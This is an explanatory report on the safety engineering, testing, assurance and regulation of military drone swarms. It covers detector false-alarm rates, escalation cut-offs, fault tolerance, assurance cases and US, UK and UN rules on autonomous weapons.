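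Showing that a detector is accurate enough takes a lot of testing. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) reports a detector that caught weak attacks in about 59 to 62 per cent of time slots, so it would typically raise the alarm in fewer than two slots. It gave no false alarms in 580 comparisons without an attack, but this only shows that its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.7 per cent. A rate of 0.7 per cent would produce 126,000 false alarms an hour in the swarm of 500.

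Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring two failed checks in a row. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall from one in a million to one in a trillion, or about one false alarm every six years of continuous flight. But a satellite-positioning error often lasts for several seconds, so the second check may fail because of the same error. Waiting for a second check also gives the drones time to get closer to each other.

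Two different sensors would be better, since a camera and a satellite receiver are less likely to make the same error at the same time. But if both must agree before an alarm is raised, an enemy could suppress a real alarm by blinding one of them.

### Stopping a chain of fire

A monitor could also limit escalation by halting new attacks when the swarm attacks faster than a set rate. The closest test is by Kekatos and colleagues, whose monitor checks a radio limit by adding up what all the vehicles have sent within a time window. It reports a breach but doesn't have to stop weapons already in flight.

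Suppose a commander expects about two attacks a minute, and the swarm halts after more than five in one minute. If attacks occur independently, normal activity will exceed this limit and cause a false halt about once an hour. Raising the limit to ten reduces false halts to about one in 2,000 hours, but lets through twice as many mistaken attacks. Real attacks tend to come in bursts, so false halts would be more common than these estimates.

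The halt also takes time to work. If each mistaken attack triggers 1.2 others on average and each reaction takes two seconds, the average total passes five attacks after about six seconds. If the order to stop goes out then and takes four seconds to reach every drone, the average total will be about ten. Munitions already in their final dive may still add to the damage.

Such a cut-off resembles the trading halts introduced after the 2010 market crash, but in war the other side may want the halt. An enemy could send out six decoys at once, wait for the swarm to attack them all, and advance while the swarm holds fire. A real mass attack would also trigger the halt. A defending swarm limited to five attacks is nearly useless if 30 enemy drones arrive in one minute.

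One solution is to count only attacks that a drone began because of a neighbour's report. The swarm would then halt for a chain reaction but not for a burst of separate sightings. But this count would miss separate attacks that all result from the same faulty recognition software. A commander could therefore also count all attacks, with a low limit for those prompted by neighbours and a much higher one for the total.

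If a drone may keep firing until it receives an order to stop, a jammer can disable the cut-off. Requiring continuous permission to fire is safer for bystanders, but it lets a jammer disarm the swarm, which might leave soldiers it was meant to defend unprotected. Jamming doesn't affect fixed permits issued before launch, but these limit the total number of attacks rather than the rate.

### When should a person step in?

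An alarm helps a human supervisor only if they can understand the swarm and predict how it will respond to a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (2015) describes both tasks as very challenging. According to Verbruggen, operators often judge a swarm by its physical appearance, which doesn't always show how well it is performing. Supervising a mostly automated system also makes people bored and inattentive, and they need time to take over in an emergency because they first have to work out what is happening.

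The operator can make things worse by acting too often. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots in search of coloured targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the operators had to keep groups of robots together. They could stop the robots, give them a heading, or switch on flocking rules that kept the robots near each other but not too close.

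Each robot misread the heading by a random amount, then gradually corrected the error by averaging with its neighbours. Two of the three conditions had a 10-second delay in each direction between the operator and the robots. One of those also had a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
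| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well the robots are linked, and a swarm with low connectivity splits more easily. When there was no delay, people gave more commands and their swarms were less connected. Walker and colleagues found that frequent, short commands gave the operator more control over direction but broke the swarm into more pieces. Each new heading introduced errors before the robots had corrected the old ones. The delay made people wait, which gave the robots time to settle.

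The delayed swarms were better connected but found fewer targets, which supports Verbruggen's warning about appearances. The predictions removed most of that loss. They assumed that each robot would keep the same speed and heading, so they would be much less reliable for drones dodging each other or under attack.

The participants chose when to give commands, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. They also had only ten minutes of training, and their robots moved at half a metre per second. Faster drones might settle sooner; the flock in Bordeaux realigned within five or six seconds of an intruder's approach. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* later formally defined this benefit of waiting.

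The advice to wait applies to commands that make the drones rearrange themselves. An order to regroup or fly home may work better a few seconds later, once the swarm has settled. An order to hold fire doesn't change the drones' headings, so the operator doesn't have that reason to delay it. Designers could therefore give the operator a separate hold-fire command that doesn't affect their movement. Some researchers cited by Verbruggen doubt that an operator could always abort the mission of a swarm that behaves dangerously, so testers would need to try this command while the swarm is crowded, split or jammed.

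## How should a swarm behave as units and links fail?

Ideally, a swarm loses performance in small, safe steps as its units, sensors or links fail, which engineers call graceful degradation. The common assumption that swarms do this automatically, because any unit can take another's place, is roughly right when units fail completely and independently, but much weaker when a unit only partly fails or one cause affects many units at once.

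Cheap, replaceable units may also break more often. *Split over n resource sharing problem* compares one capable robot that never fails with groups of simpler robots, whose failure rate rises with group size. In one setting of this 2026 model, groups of 1,000 always covered more ground than the single robot, but small groups eventually fell behind because too many of their robots failed.

### Why a dead robot can be better than a damaged one

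In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) examined a swarm designed to surround a beacon, as marine robots might surround an oil spill. Each robot regularly broadcast its own identity and those of its neighbours, and turned back if it lost too many connections. Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults and judged how each would affect five group behaviours, such as staying together and moving towards the beacon. They assumed that only a few robots had the fault, conservatively less than 5 per cent of the swarm.

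Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, nine had minor effects and six were serious. A robot that lost all power did the least harm, because the others drove around it. But if a robot's motors failed while its radio still worked, it could hold the whole group in place, because its neighbours kept turning back to stay in contact. All six serious combinations involved a robot that was stuck but still connected.

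Winfield and Nembrini concluded that swarms deserve to be called robust, but later experiments led Winfield to a more cautious view. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield used ten e-puck robots that had to reach an infrared beacon as a group. Each robot could detect whether the beacon was visible, but not its direction. Robots that could see it kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others, which gradually moved the group towards the beacon. The effect needed at least five robots.

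The team disabled one or two robots and measured how long the others took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each fault.

| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

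The robots with dead motors kept flashing the infrared signal that attracted their neighbours. Even in the six successful runs with two such robots, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with them.

A quadcopter with a dead motor would probably crash rather than hold its group in place, but other partial faults could do similar harm. Suppose a drone's camera fails but the drone keeps claiming areas to search. The other drones will leave those areas to it, so no drone will search them properly. If the drone had crashed, its claims would eventually expire and another drone could take over.

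### How many units have to survive?

If a task needs at least *k* working units out of *n*, and units fail independently, the chance that enough are still working is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *r*^*i* (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *i*), added up from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

Here *r* is the chance that one unit is still working, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *n*. If a unit runs for an average time *M* before it fails, *r* after time *t* is e^(−*t*/*M*).

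Bjerknes and Winfield took *M* to be eight hours, based on an earlier study of 13 robots from three manufacturers. At that value, each robot has an 81 per cent chance of still working after 100 minutes. The chance that at least five of ten robots are still working is 99.5 per cent after 100 minutes, 84 per cent after four hours and 29 per cent after eight.

According to this formula, adding ten spare robots to a swarm of ten cuts the chance of having fewer than five after 100 minutes to less than one in 100 million.

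The simple formula leaves out the time the group loses to each damaged robot. A larger group takes longer to get clear because it moves more slowly and has farther to go. Bjerknes and Winfield estimated this time at about 88 seconds per robot in the group. Their swarm always recovered from one motor failure in ten robots but not from two, so they assumed that 90 per cent of the robots had to keep working during that time. Their values give the following results.

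| Robots | Time to get clear of a damaged robot | Chance that at least 90% keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 96% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 51% |
| 100 | 2 hours 26 minutes | almost zero |

If the robots lasted three times as long on average, a swarm of 70 would be about as reliable as the swarm of 20 in the table. The model shows that adding units can make a swarm less reliable, but 40 is not a general limit for swarms, because the model extrapolates from tests with ten robots and assumes the most harmful kind of failure.

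#### One cause, many failures

Identical units usually share their software, parts and radio frequencies, so a weakness in any of these can lead to a common-cause failure. This can happen even without a central controller, although Winfield and Nembrini argued that the lack of one leaves a swarm with "no common mode failure point".

If there is a 2 per cent chance that jamming or a faulty update disables every robot during the 100 minutes, the ten-robot swarm's chance of failure rises from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent. The 20-robot swarm's chance rises from less than one in 100 million to 2 per cent, and more spares won't reduce it. One cause can bring down many aircraft, as happened when almost 90 drones fell at the Sydney show.

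Using different types of drone can help, because they are less likely to share a fault. But *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) points out that a mixed swarm may depend on a few drones that relay messages between the others. If a relay fails, the swarm can split, so some of its units are no longer replaceable.

### When should a silent drone count as lost?

A drone that crashes usually can't announce it, so the others have to infer the loss from its silence. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, each drone's claim to a place in the formation fades unless the drone keeps renewing it. The places are ranked so that any number of survivors can fill the top ones and still cover the whole shape fairly evenly, without needing to know how many drones are left.

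When half the drones in a simulated swarm of 34 vanished without warning, the rest refilled 90 per cent of the most important places in 96 per cent of runs. When three-quarters vanished, the rest did so in 71 per cent of runs. After the loss of half the drones, the median repair took 186 time steps, or about 19 seconds at ten steps a second. A central computer with immediate information about the losses took 27 steps. The swarm spent about 40 per cent of its repair time waiting for the lost drones' claims to fade.

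If claims faded faster, the swarm would make repairs sooner, but it would more often treat a live drone with a poor radio link as lost. In one test with a very short radio range and 80 per cent of messages lost, a method whose claims never expired formed the shape in 97 per cent of runs, compared with 77 per cent for the method with fading claims. In another test, with less message loss but noisier motors and only a partial view of the formation, the method whose claims never expired succeeded in 5 per cent of runs, compared with 98 per cent for the method with fading claims. How long claims should last therefore depends on conditions that an enemy can change.

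The chance of mistaking a working drone for a lost one also rises with the size of the swarm. Suppose 100 drones each expect one message a second, and interference randomly blocks half of these messages. If a drone counts as lost after ten missed messages in a row, this mistake will happen about every 20 seconds. If the limit is 20 messages, it will happen about once every six hours. Jamming often blocks many messages in a row, so real mistakes would be more frequent.

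Reassigning work also takes time. In *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (2026), a search swarm succeeded in 97 and 93 per cent of trials in two scenarios with deliberate faults. Reassigning tasks took an average of 13.1 and 17.7 seconds, long enough for a drone flying at 20 metres per second to travel more than 250 metres. The remaining failures were deadlocks, so replacing a lost searcher did not solve crowding.

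### When neighbours send false messages

A drone under enemy control can do more damage than a silent one. In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust*, Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on five honest robots that had to agree on a heading. Three malicious robots each invented two extra identities, so the honest robots heard from nine false members. Without protection, the honest robots agreed on a false heading and crashed.

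The team's filter gives each robot a series of readings about every incoming link. In this test, the readings came from measurements of the radio signal. Each reading only has to be more accurate than a guess. A robot ignores a link until the readings together make it very unlikely that the link is false. Across 35 recorded trials, the filter never accepted a false link. An older method eventually excluded the false links, but first let in an average of 70.3 false messages per trial. In every trial, those messages pulled the robots outside the range of their original headings.

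The disadvantage is a slow start. The filter needed about 40 readings per link to classify all the honest robots as trustworthy, which takes 40 seconds at one reading a second. In simulations with 500 honest robots, it needed about 90 readings. Drones that depend on each other's messages to avoid collisions would need another way to keep apart during that time, such as onboard cameras.

Voting is another defence. In *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 12 real robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark while up to four of them colluded to mislead the rest. In 200 trials, 160 of them with attackers, the swarm rejected every proposal that came from the attackers' reports. Robots holding more than two-thirds of the voting weight had to take part in each decision, so the guarantee holds only while attackers control no more than a third. If a jammer silenced half the swarm,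 the rest couldn't decide anything at first. The system gradually takes voting weight away from inactive robots, which helps it recover but also penalises honest robots that have lost contact.

Excluding suspected robots can shrink a swarm unnecessarily. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) describes robots that vote to remove members they suspect of sending false data. The robots also removed many honest members. One reason was a rule that treated estimates very close to the group's average as a sign of collusion, so honest robots looked more suspicious as they came to agree.

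### When every drone loses its position

In *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (Horyna, Jung and colleagues, 2025), three real drones lost satellite positioning at the same moment, as they might under jamming. Each then steered only by its neighbours' relative positions. They kept their formation and didn't collide, but the group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres per second.

No drone could detect the drift from relative positions, because these don't change when every drone moves the same way. In simulation, four drones without the method drifted apart in different directions, so staying together was an improvement. A group of eight also drifted less than a group of four. But near a border or a crowd, an intact formation that has left its permitted area could be more dangerous than a single stray drone. The flights also emulated the relative measurements by adding noise to satellite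 data, so they did not test whether real sensors would work as well.

### Falling back in steps

As more things go wrong, a swarm can give up its mission in stages. The table lists possible stages, what might trigger each one and how each stage could create a new problem for the swarm. Most of these problems are inferred from the rules, not observed in field tests.

| Response | Possible trigger | New group failure |
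|---|---|---|
| Shrink the task | Too few working drones | Separated groups choose the same tasks |
| Widen the spacing | Larger position errors | Radio links break and the swarm splits |
| Stop new engagements | Unreliable target identification | Drones keep claiming targets they won't attack |
| Hold position | Blocked route or conflicting data | Drones bunch up and hold back their neighbours |
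| Return | Low battery or too few drones to continue | Many drones arrive at one point together |
| Land | No safe way home | Armed drones come down near people or roads |

Shrinking the task can worsen the duplication that follows a network split. Suppose 100 drones are searching 100 sectors ranked by importance, and a lost link divides them into two groups of 50. Each group may drop the 50 least important sectors, so that both search the same top 50.

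Jamming can also require opposite changes in spacing. If it makes satellite positions less accurate, the drones should spread out to avoid collisions. If it shortens their radio range, they should move closer together to stay in contact. On a square grid with a radio range of 50 metres, a drone away from the edge has 20 neighbours in range at a spacing of 20 metres, but only four at 40 metres. A few more losses could then cut off part of the swarm. Cameras or other sensors that measure the distances between drones directly would let them stay close without relying on satellite positions.

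Stopping new engagements works best if a drone also gives up its claims, so that others can take over its targets. But this passes the targets to drones that haven't detected a fault. If all the cameras have the same defect and only some drones notice, the drones that don't notice will take over the targets.

A drone that holds position with its radio on may act like the e-puck with dead motors, because its neighbours' cohesion rule will keep them close to it. It should therefore also signal them to leave it out of their cohesion calculations, though they must still avoid hitting it. Fixed-wing drones would have to circle, which takes more space than holding position.

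Drones returning home can overload the landing area, as those with low batteries did in the Fort Campbell simulations. Suppose 100 drones arrive together with five minutes of battery left, and one can land every five seconds. About 60 will land in time, and about 40 will run out of power. Sending drones home in groups, or to several landing sites, would prevent this, but the drones would need to start back before their batteries were low.

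### Golden Horde's fail-safe location

Some weapons, such as glide bombs, can't hold, return or land. In December 2020 the US Air Force tested two glide bombs that could share data and choose targets together, under its Golden Horde programme. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), an F-16 released the bombs, which made radio contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer. Under rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, the jammer was not the highest-priority target. The bombs then worked together to identify the two highest-priority targets.

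An "improper weapon software load" prevented the new guidance commands from reaching the bombs' navigation systems. Both bombs hit a preset fail-safe location because they had no updated target locations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported.

This was a partial, common-cause failure. The radios, seekers and joint targeting all worked, but the same error kept both bombs from acting on the result. In a larger swarm, the extra bombs meant as backups might have gone elsewhere because their shared data showed the two targets as taken.

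The default was useful because the bombs came down at a place the planners had chosen. But it is safe only while that place stays clear of people. Officials can keep people off a test range, but in a battle, civilians or friendly troops might move into the chosen place after launch, and the bombs would have no way to detect them. False satellite signals could also make a bomb miss the location, even if it was still empty. If a whole swarm had the same default, one software error could send every munition to one point.

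Planners could give munitions different fail-safe locations and an expiry time for each, but a glide bomb must still land somewhere. Preventing it from exploding would reduce the immediate danger but leave an unexploded weapon on the ground. AFRL (2021) reported a successful second test with four bombs in February 2021. That suggests the team fixed the loading error, but one more test gives little evidence of how often the fail-safe would be needed.

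### Finish the mission or stop?

Jamming creates the same dilemma for the whole mission as it does for a cut-off on attacks. A jammer can defeat a swarm that stops whenever it loses contact, but if the swarm continues, its commander can't call off an attack when civilians appear or a ceasefire begins. A military buyer may prefer the swarm that continues because it is more likely to finish its mission, but its mistakes are harder to limit.

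A swarm can technically continue its mission after its links fail. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* describes swarms that coordinate without messages, which makes them immune to jamming of their radio links but less efficient. The review also cites a study in which drones trained under simulated jamming had a 40 per cent higher mission success rate than drones using traditional protocols. That rate doesn't measure whether the commander would still have wanted the mission to continue.

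What a drone should do after losing contact depends on its task. One that keeps photographing a wood will usually do little harm, while one that keeps choosing targets could do a great deal. A swarm could therefore continue its search but start no new attacks. Designers also need to distinguish between losing contact with the commander and losing contact with the other drones. Drones that have lost only their commander can still divide up work among themselves, but a drone that has lost contact with both may duplicate the others' work.

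A drone cut off from the others might also try to rejoin them. *A Case Study in Recovery of Drones using Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) simulates a drone that gets lost through a fault or an attack, searches in set directions and finds its way back while avoiding unsafe regions. The system's designers are still working on cases in which the control software cannot determine whether the drone is already in an unsafe region, which could easily happen under jamming.

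For attacks that a commander has already approved, a time limit is a compromise. Suppose that each minute there is a 2 per cent chance of something happening that would make a strike wrong. The risk is about 10 per cent after five minutes without contact and 45 per cent after half an hour. An approval that expires after five minutes without contact would let a munition near its target finish the attack despite a short burst of jamming, but would stop one that had been cut off for much longer. An enemy who could jam the swarm for more than five minutes would still prevent the later attacks, and a commander who wants to limit mistakes has to accept that.

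## What must be shown before a swarm is fielded?

Before officials approve a swarm, they need a single structured argument, supported by all the evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers call this an assurance case. It starts from a claim, such as "fifty of these drones can search this valley in winds of up to 10 metres per second without hitting each other". The engineers then break that claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each.

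A proof might show that the drones stay apart as long as their position estimates are accurate to within 2.5 metres. Test flights must then establish how often the estimates are that accurate. The proof does not cover traffic jams, so these are studied in simulation. During the mission, a runtime monitor lands any drone whose position becomes too uncertain for the proof to apply.

Suppose the flights show that position errors exceed the proof's limit on one mission in 1,000, and that the monitor normally catches 95 per cent of such errors. That leaves one mission in 20,000 unprotected, but only if the position errors and the monitor's failures have separate causes. If half of the errors come from a jammer that also disables the monitor, the figure rises to about one in 1,900. An assurance case therefore has to identify which safeguards could fail together.

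### The six stages of AERoS

Most robot safety standards deal with one robot at a time. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a process for building an assurance case for a whole swarm, in which developers can return to an earlier stage whenever they find a problem. It adapts University of York guidance on machine learning and uses as its example the robot cloakroom that the team later modelled and tested.

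In the first stage, developers list the hazards the swarm could create, such as robots blocking a critical path. They also describe the surroundings, the robots' sensors, what each robot can learn from its neighbours, and the number of robots. They use this information to set safety requirements for the swarm that don't depend on how the robots are programmed.

The second stage turns these requirements into measurable limits. AERoS specifies emergent behaviour mainly by setting such limits on the group, regardless of which interactions produce the behaviour.

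| Type of requirement | Example from the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Performance | Fewer than one collision a day at over 0.5 metres per second without faults, and fewer than two with faults |
| Adaptability | Every robot outside the delivery area moves at least once every 100 seconds |
| Human safety | Robots travel at less than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee |
| Environment | The swarm works with up to four objects, including robots, per square metre |

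For the first three types, developers set separate limits for normal operation, operation with faults and the worst acceptable case. A safety expert reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the team checked all but one in a simulation of its laboratory. The unchecked requirement was that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that transmit their location to the robots. Civilians in a war zone won't carry such devices, so a military swarm would need another way to detect civilians.

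In the third stage, developers decide what the tests must cover and what information each robot may use. In the cloakroom, robots may receive data only from other robots within 5 metres. Tests must include every type of fault and give equal weight to each environment. Developers must also define success precisely. A box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. This stage produces a test environment, a set of measurements and a log of assumptions.

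In the fourth stage, developers write the robots' rules by hand or let software evolve them, then test whether the group does its job. They record how each design choice meets the requirements.

The fifth stage checks the rules against each safety limit, using a method suited to that limit. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest simulation or physical tests for robots with faulty wheels, because their motion is hard to model mathematically. They suggest probabilistic model checking for limits on how long robots stand still. The results go into a verification log.

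In the last stage, developers install the rules on real robots, list the ways everyday use may differ from the tests, and run realistic trials. They must be able to shut down the entire swarm in an emergency, which is much harder with munitions in flight than with robots in a cloakroom.

At the end of each stage, developers complete a template argument that links the new evidence to a safety claim. Together, the six completed arguments form the safety case.

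### Why a completed process isn't proof of safety

A developer can complete all six stages and still have an unsafe swarm. One of the cloakroom requirements is that high-speed collisions rise by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. To confirm such a small difference by counting, testers would need about five million collisions with the fault and five million without it. At one collision a day, that would take more than 10,000 years. A developer might instead run a few hundred simulations, see no increase and record the requirement as met.

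The limit of one high-speed collision a day is far easier to test. If collisions occur at random, three days without one are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one a day.

Abeywickrama and colleagues leave a worked example of the full process to future work, and their cloakroom scenario does not include an enemy. In their later tests, the cloakroom robots kept entering the area near the fire exit, which shows that careful evidence can count against a swarm.

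A British military safety case has failed before. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

### What the American rules require

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Both must go through realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive doesn't specify how many units to test together or what failure rate is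 acceptable, and it leaves officials to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The directive mainly aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also includes unacceptable collateral damage. A chain of mistaken shots clearly fits this definition. A duplicated strike fits only if it causes unacceptable collateral damage, because the commander did intend to hit the target. A collision between two drones involves no use of force, so it would normally count only as a "failure", the directive's broader term for a loss of intended function. A buyer worried about crowding therefore needs separate requirements for it.

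Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some operator-supervised defensive systems that attack only equipment. A swarm whose operator selects every target can therefore avoid the senior review, though it must still be tested. The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones, even though a foreign government could mistake an unarmed swarm for an attack. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the testing rules.

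#### One weapon or five hundred?

The directive refers throughout to a "weapon system", which the Pentagon's dictionary defines as one or more weapons with their related equipment. Officials can therefore review a swarm as a single system, but the directive doesn't explicitly require them to.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" chosen by an operator, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definitions leave unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. If this counts as choosing new targets, the swarm is an autonomous weapon and may need senior approval.

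CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. For a swarm, this would make it harder to approve each drone separately while overlooking the exchanges between them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how officials have applied the directive's line about emergent behaviour. The department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

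#### Changes since 2023

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, so the requirements described here come from the 2023 version. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for rigorous testing and for standard test methods within 120 days.

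The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law. Its draft defence bill would require ways for operators to intervene, records of how weapons select targets, and a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The repository could be particularly useful for swarms, because a jam or a duplicated assignment rarely leaves wreckage to investigate.

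### British rules and legal reviews

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover AI from development through to use and require defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for it. Whether they apply to a swarm depends on what counts as AI rather than on how many units interact. A swarm that runs on a few handwritten rules could be hard to classify, even though it can produce every group failure described so far.

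Lawyers must also review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Department of Defense rules require a legal review when the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous weapon. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another before fielding.

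These reviews depend on technical evidence. A lawyer assessing likely harm to civilians needs to know whether three warheads could arrive where the commander approved one. If the only tests involved eight drones, the lawyer has little basis for judging what 500 would do.

### The UN talks of 2026

International talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have not added any binding requirement for swarms. According to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays a Washington Post report based on three unnamed people, American and Russian diplomats removed two provisions from a draft text in September 2026. One required autonomous weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and the other provided for a person to check certain targets that AI had identified. Predictability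 is especially important for swarms because their group behaviour may surprise even their designers.

The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Its members gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as reported in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They chose "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

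About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which could include a swarm whose behaviour nobody can forecast.

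*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that existing humanitarian law applies until states agree on new rules. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, however many drones they launch, but it doesn't specify how to test a swarm.

### From 50 units to 500

Suppose officials approve a swarm of 50 armed drones, and a year later the army wants to fly 500. The American directive requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. The directive doesn't list changes in the number of units. Officials could treat 500 drones as a new mission, or they could have set a maximum in the original approval, but the directive doesn't require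 either.

Tests of 50 drones are much weaker evidence about a swarm of 500. Fifty drones form 1,225 pairs, while 500 form 124,750, about 102 times as many. If the smaller swarm has flown for 10,000 hours without a conflict, its rate is probably below 3 conflicts in 10,000 hours. If the larger swarm uses the same airspace and the risk grows with the number of pairs, the same record shows only that its rate is probably below about 3 conflicts in 100 hours. The test record also can't rule out an abrupt change in behaviour at, say, 200 drones.

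Some evidence still applies after a swarm changes. A motor test remains valid whatever the size of the swarm, and ten single-use firing permits still limit 500 drones to ten shots. The table lists what testers would probably need to add after each kind of change. These additions are inferred from how swarms have failed in trials and simulations, and are not official requirements.

| Change | Evidence that should still hold | New evidence needed |
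|---|---|---|
| 500 units, same software | Tests of single drones; the cap on shots | Simulation of 500 at launch, over the target and on return; a radio test with 500 transmitters; flights at intermediate sizes |
| New software, still 50 units | Tests of airframes, motors and batteries | New proofs for any changed rules; a new search for failures; a new count of clean runs; test flights |
| Two types of drone, 50 in total | Tests of each type alone | Checks that both types avoid each other and share target lists correctly; tests with relay drones missing; joint flights with synchronised logs |

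Testers should begin with the tests that are cheapest and most likely to reveal a problem. For example, five hundred drones may overload a radio channel that works for 50, and engineers can check this with transmitters on the ground before launching any drones.

Testers could then fly 100 drones, followed by 200, and compare the smallest gaps between drones and the longest delays with the simulator's predictions. If the simulator is badly wrong at 100, they have no good reason to trust it at 500. Even if it is right at 200, the swarm might still fail at 300, so the approval should not go far beyond the largest swarm that has flown.

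#### New software and mixed swarms

Department of Defense rules require tests after software changes to check that critical safety features still work. Some changes may require new operational tests of the whole system. But before fielding, developers must also show that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If they update it every week to keep up with an enemy, they have to restart the count of clean runs each time.

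One solution is to keep the collision filter and firing permits in a separate program that routine updates can't alter. Testers could then rely on earlier evidence that those limits work and focus on what the updated mission software might do within them, such as sending every drone to the same place.

A mixed swarm can fail even if each type of drone is safe on its own. Suppose two drones must stay 10 metres apart, and each is programmed to assume the other will brake at 4 metres per second squared. If they fly towards each other at 10 metres per second each and start braking 35 metres apart, they stop with exactly 10 metres between them. If one is a new model that can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop instead of 12.5. Together they need 37.5 metres, so they collide. No one would find the problem in their separate test records without comparing the two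 drones' braking assumptions.

### Field early or test first?

The strongest support for fielding early comes from the people running Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to adopt autonomous systems faster. In a letter dated 19 October 2026, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote that the military would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to drop. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* also quotes their promise that the systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

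There is a good technical argument for this approach. Testers can't fully model an opponent they haven't met, and the enemy may change during the years a swarm spends in testing. Soldiers also go without the swarm during that time.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied similar reasoning to counter-drone systems in a memo signed on 28 September. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and may get interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. The department generally wants legal reviews finished within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department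 of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the department's announcement.

The memo could cover a swarm that defends a base against drones, though it isn't about swarms in general. If it does, officials would have to decide whether flying ten times as many units is a material change. The increase in the number of pairs of units, which is more than a hundredfold, is by itself a strong reason to say that it is.

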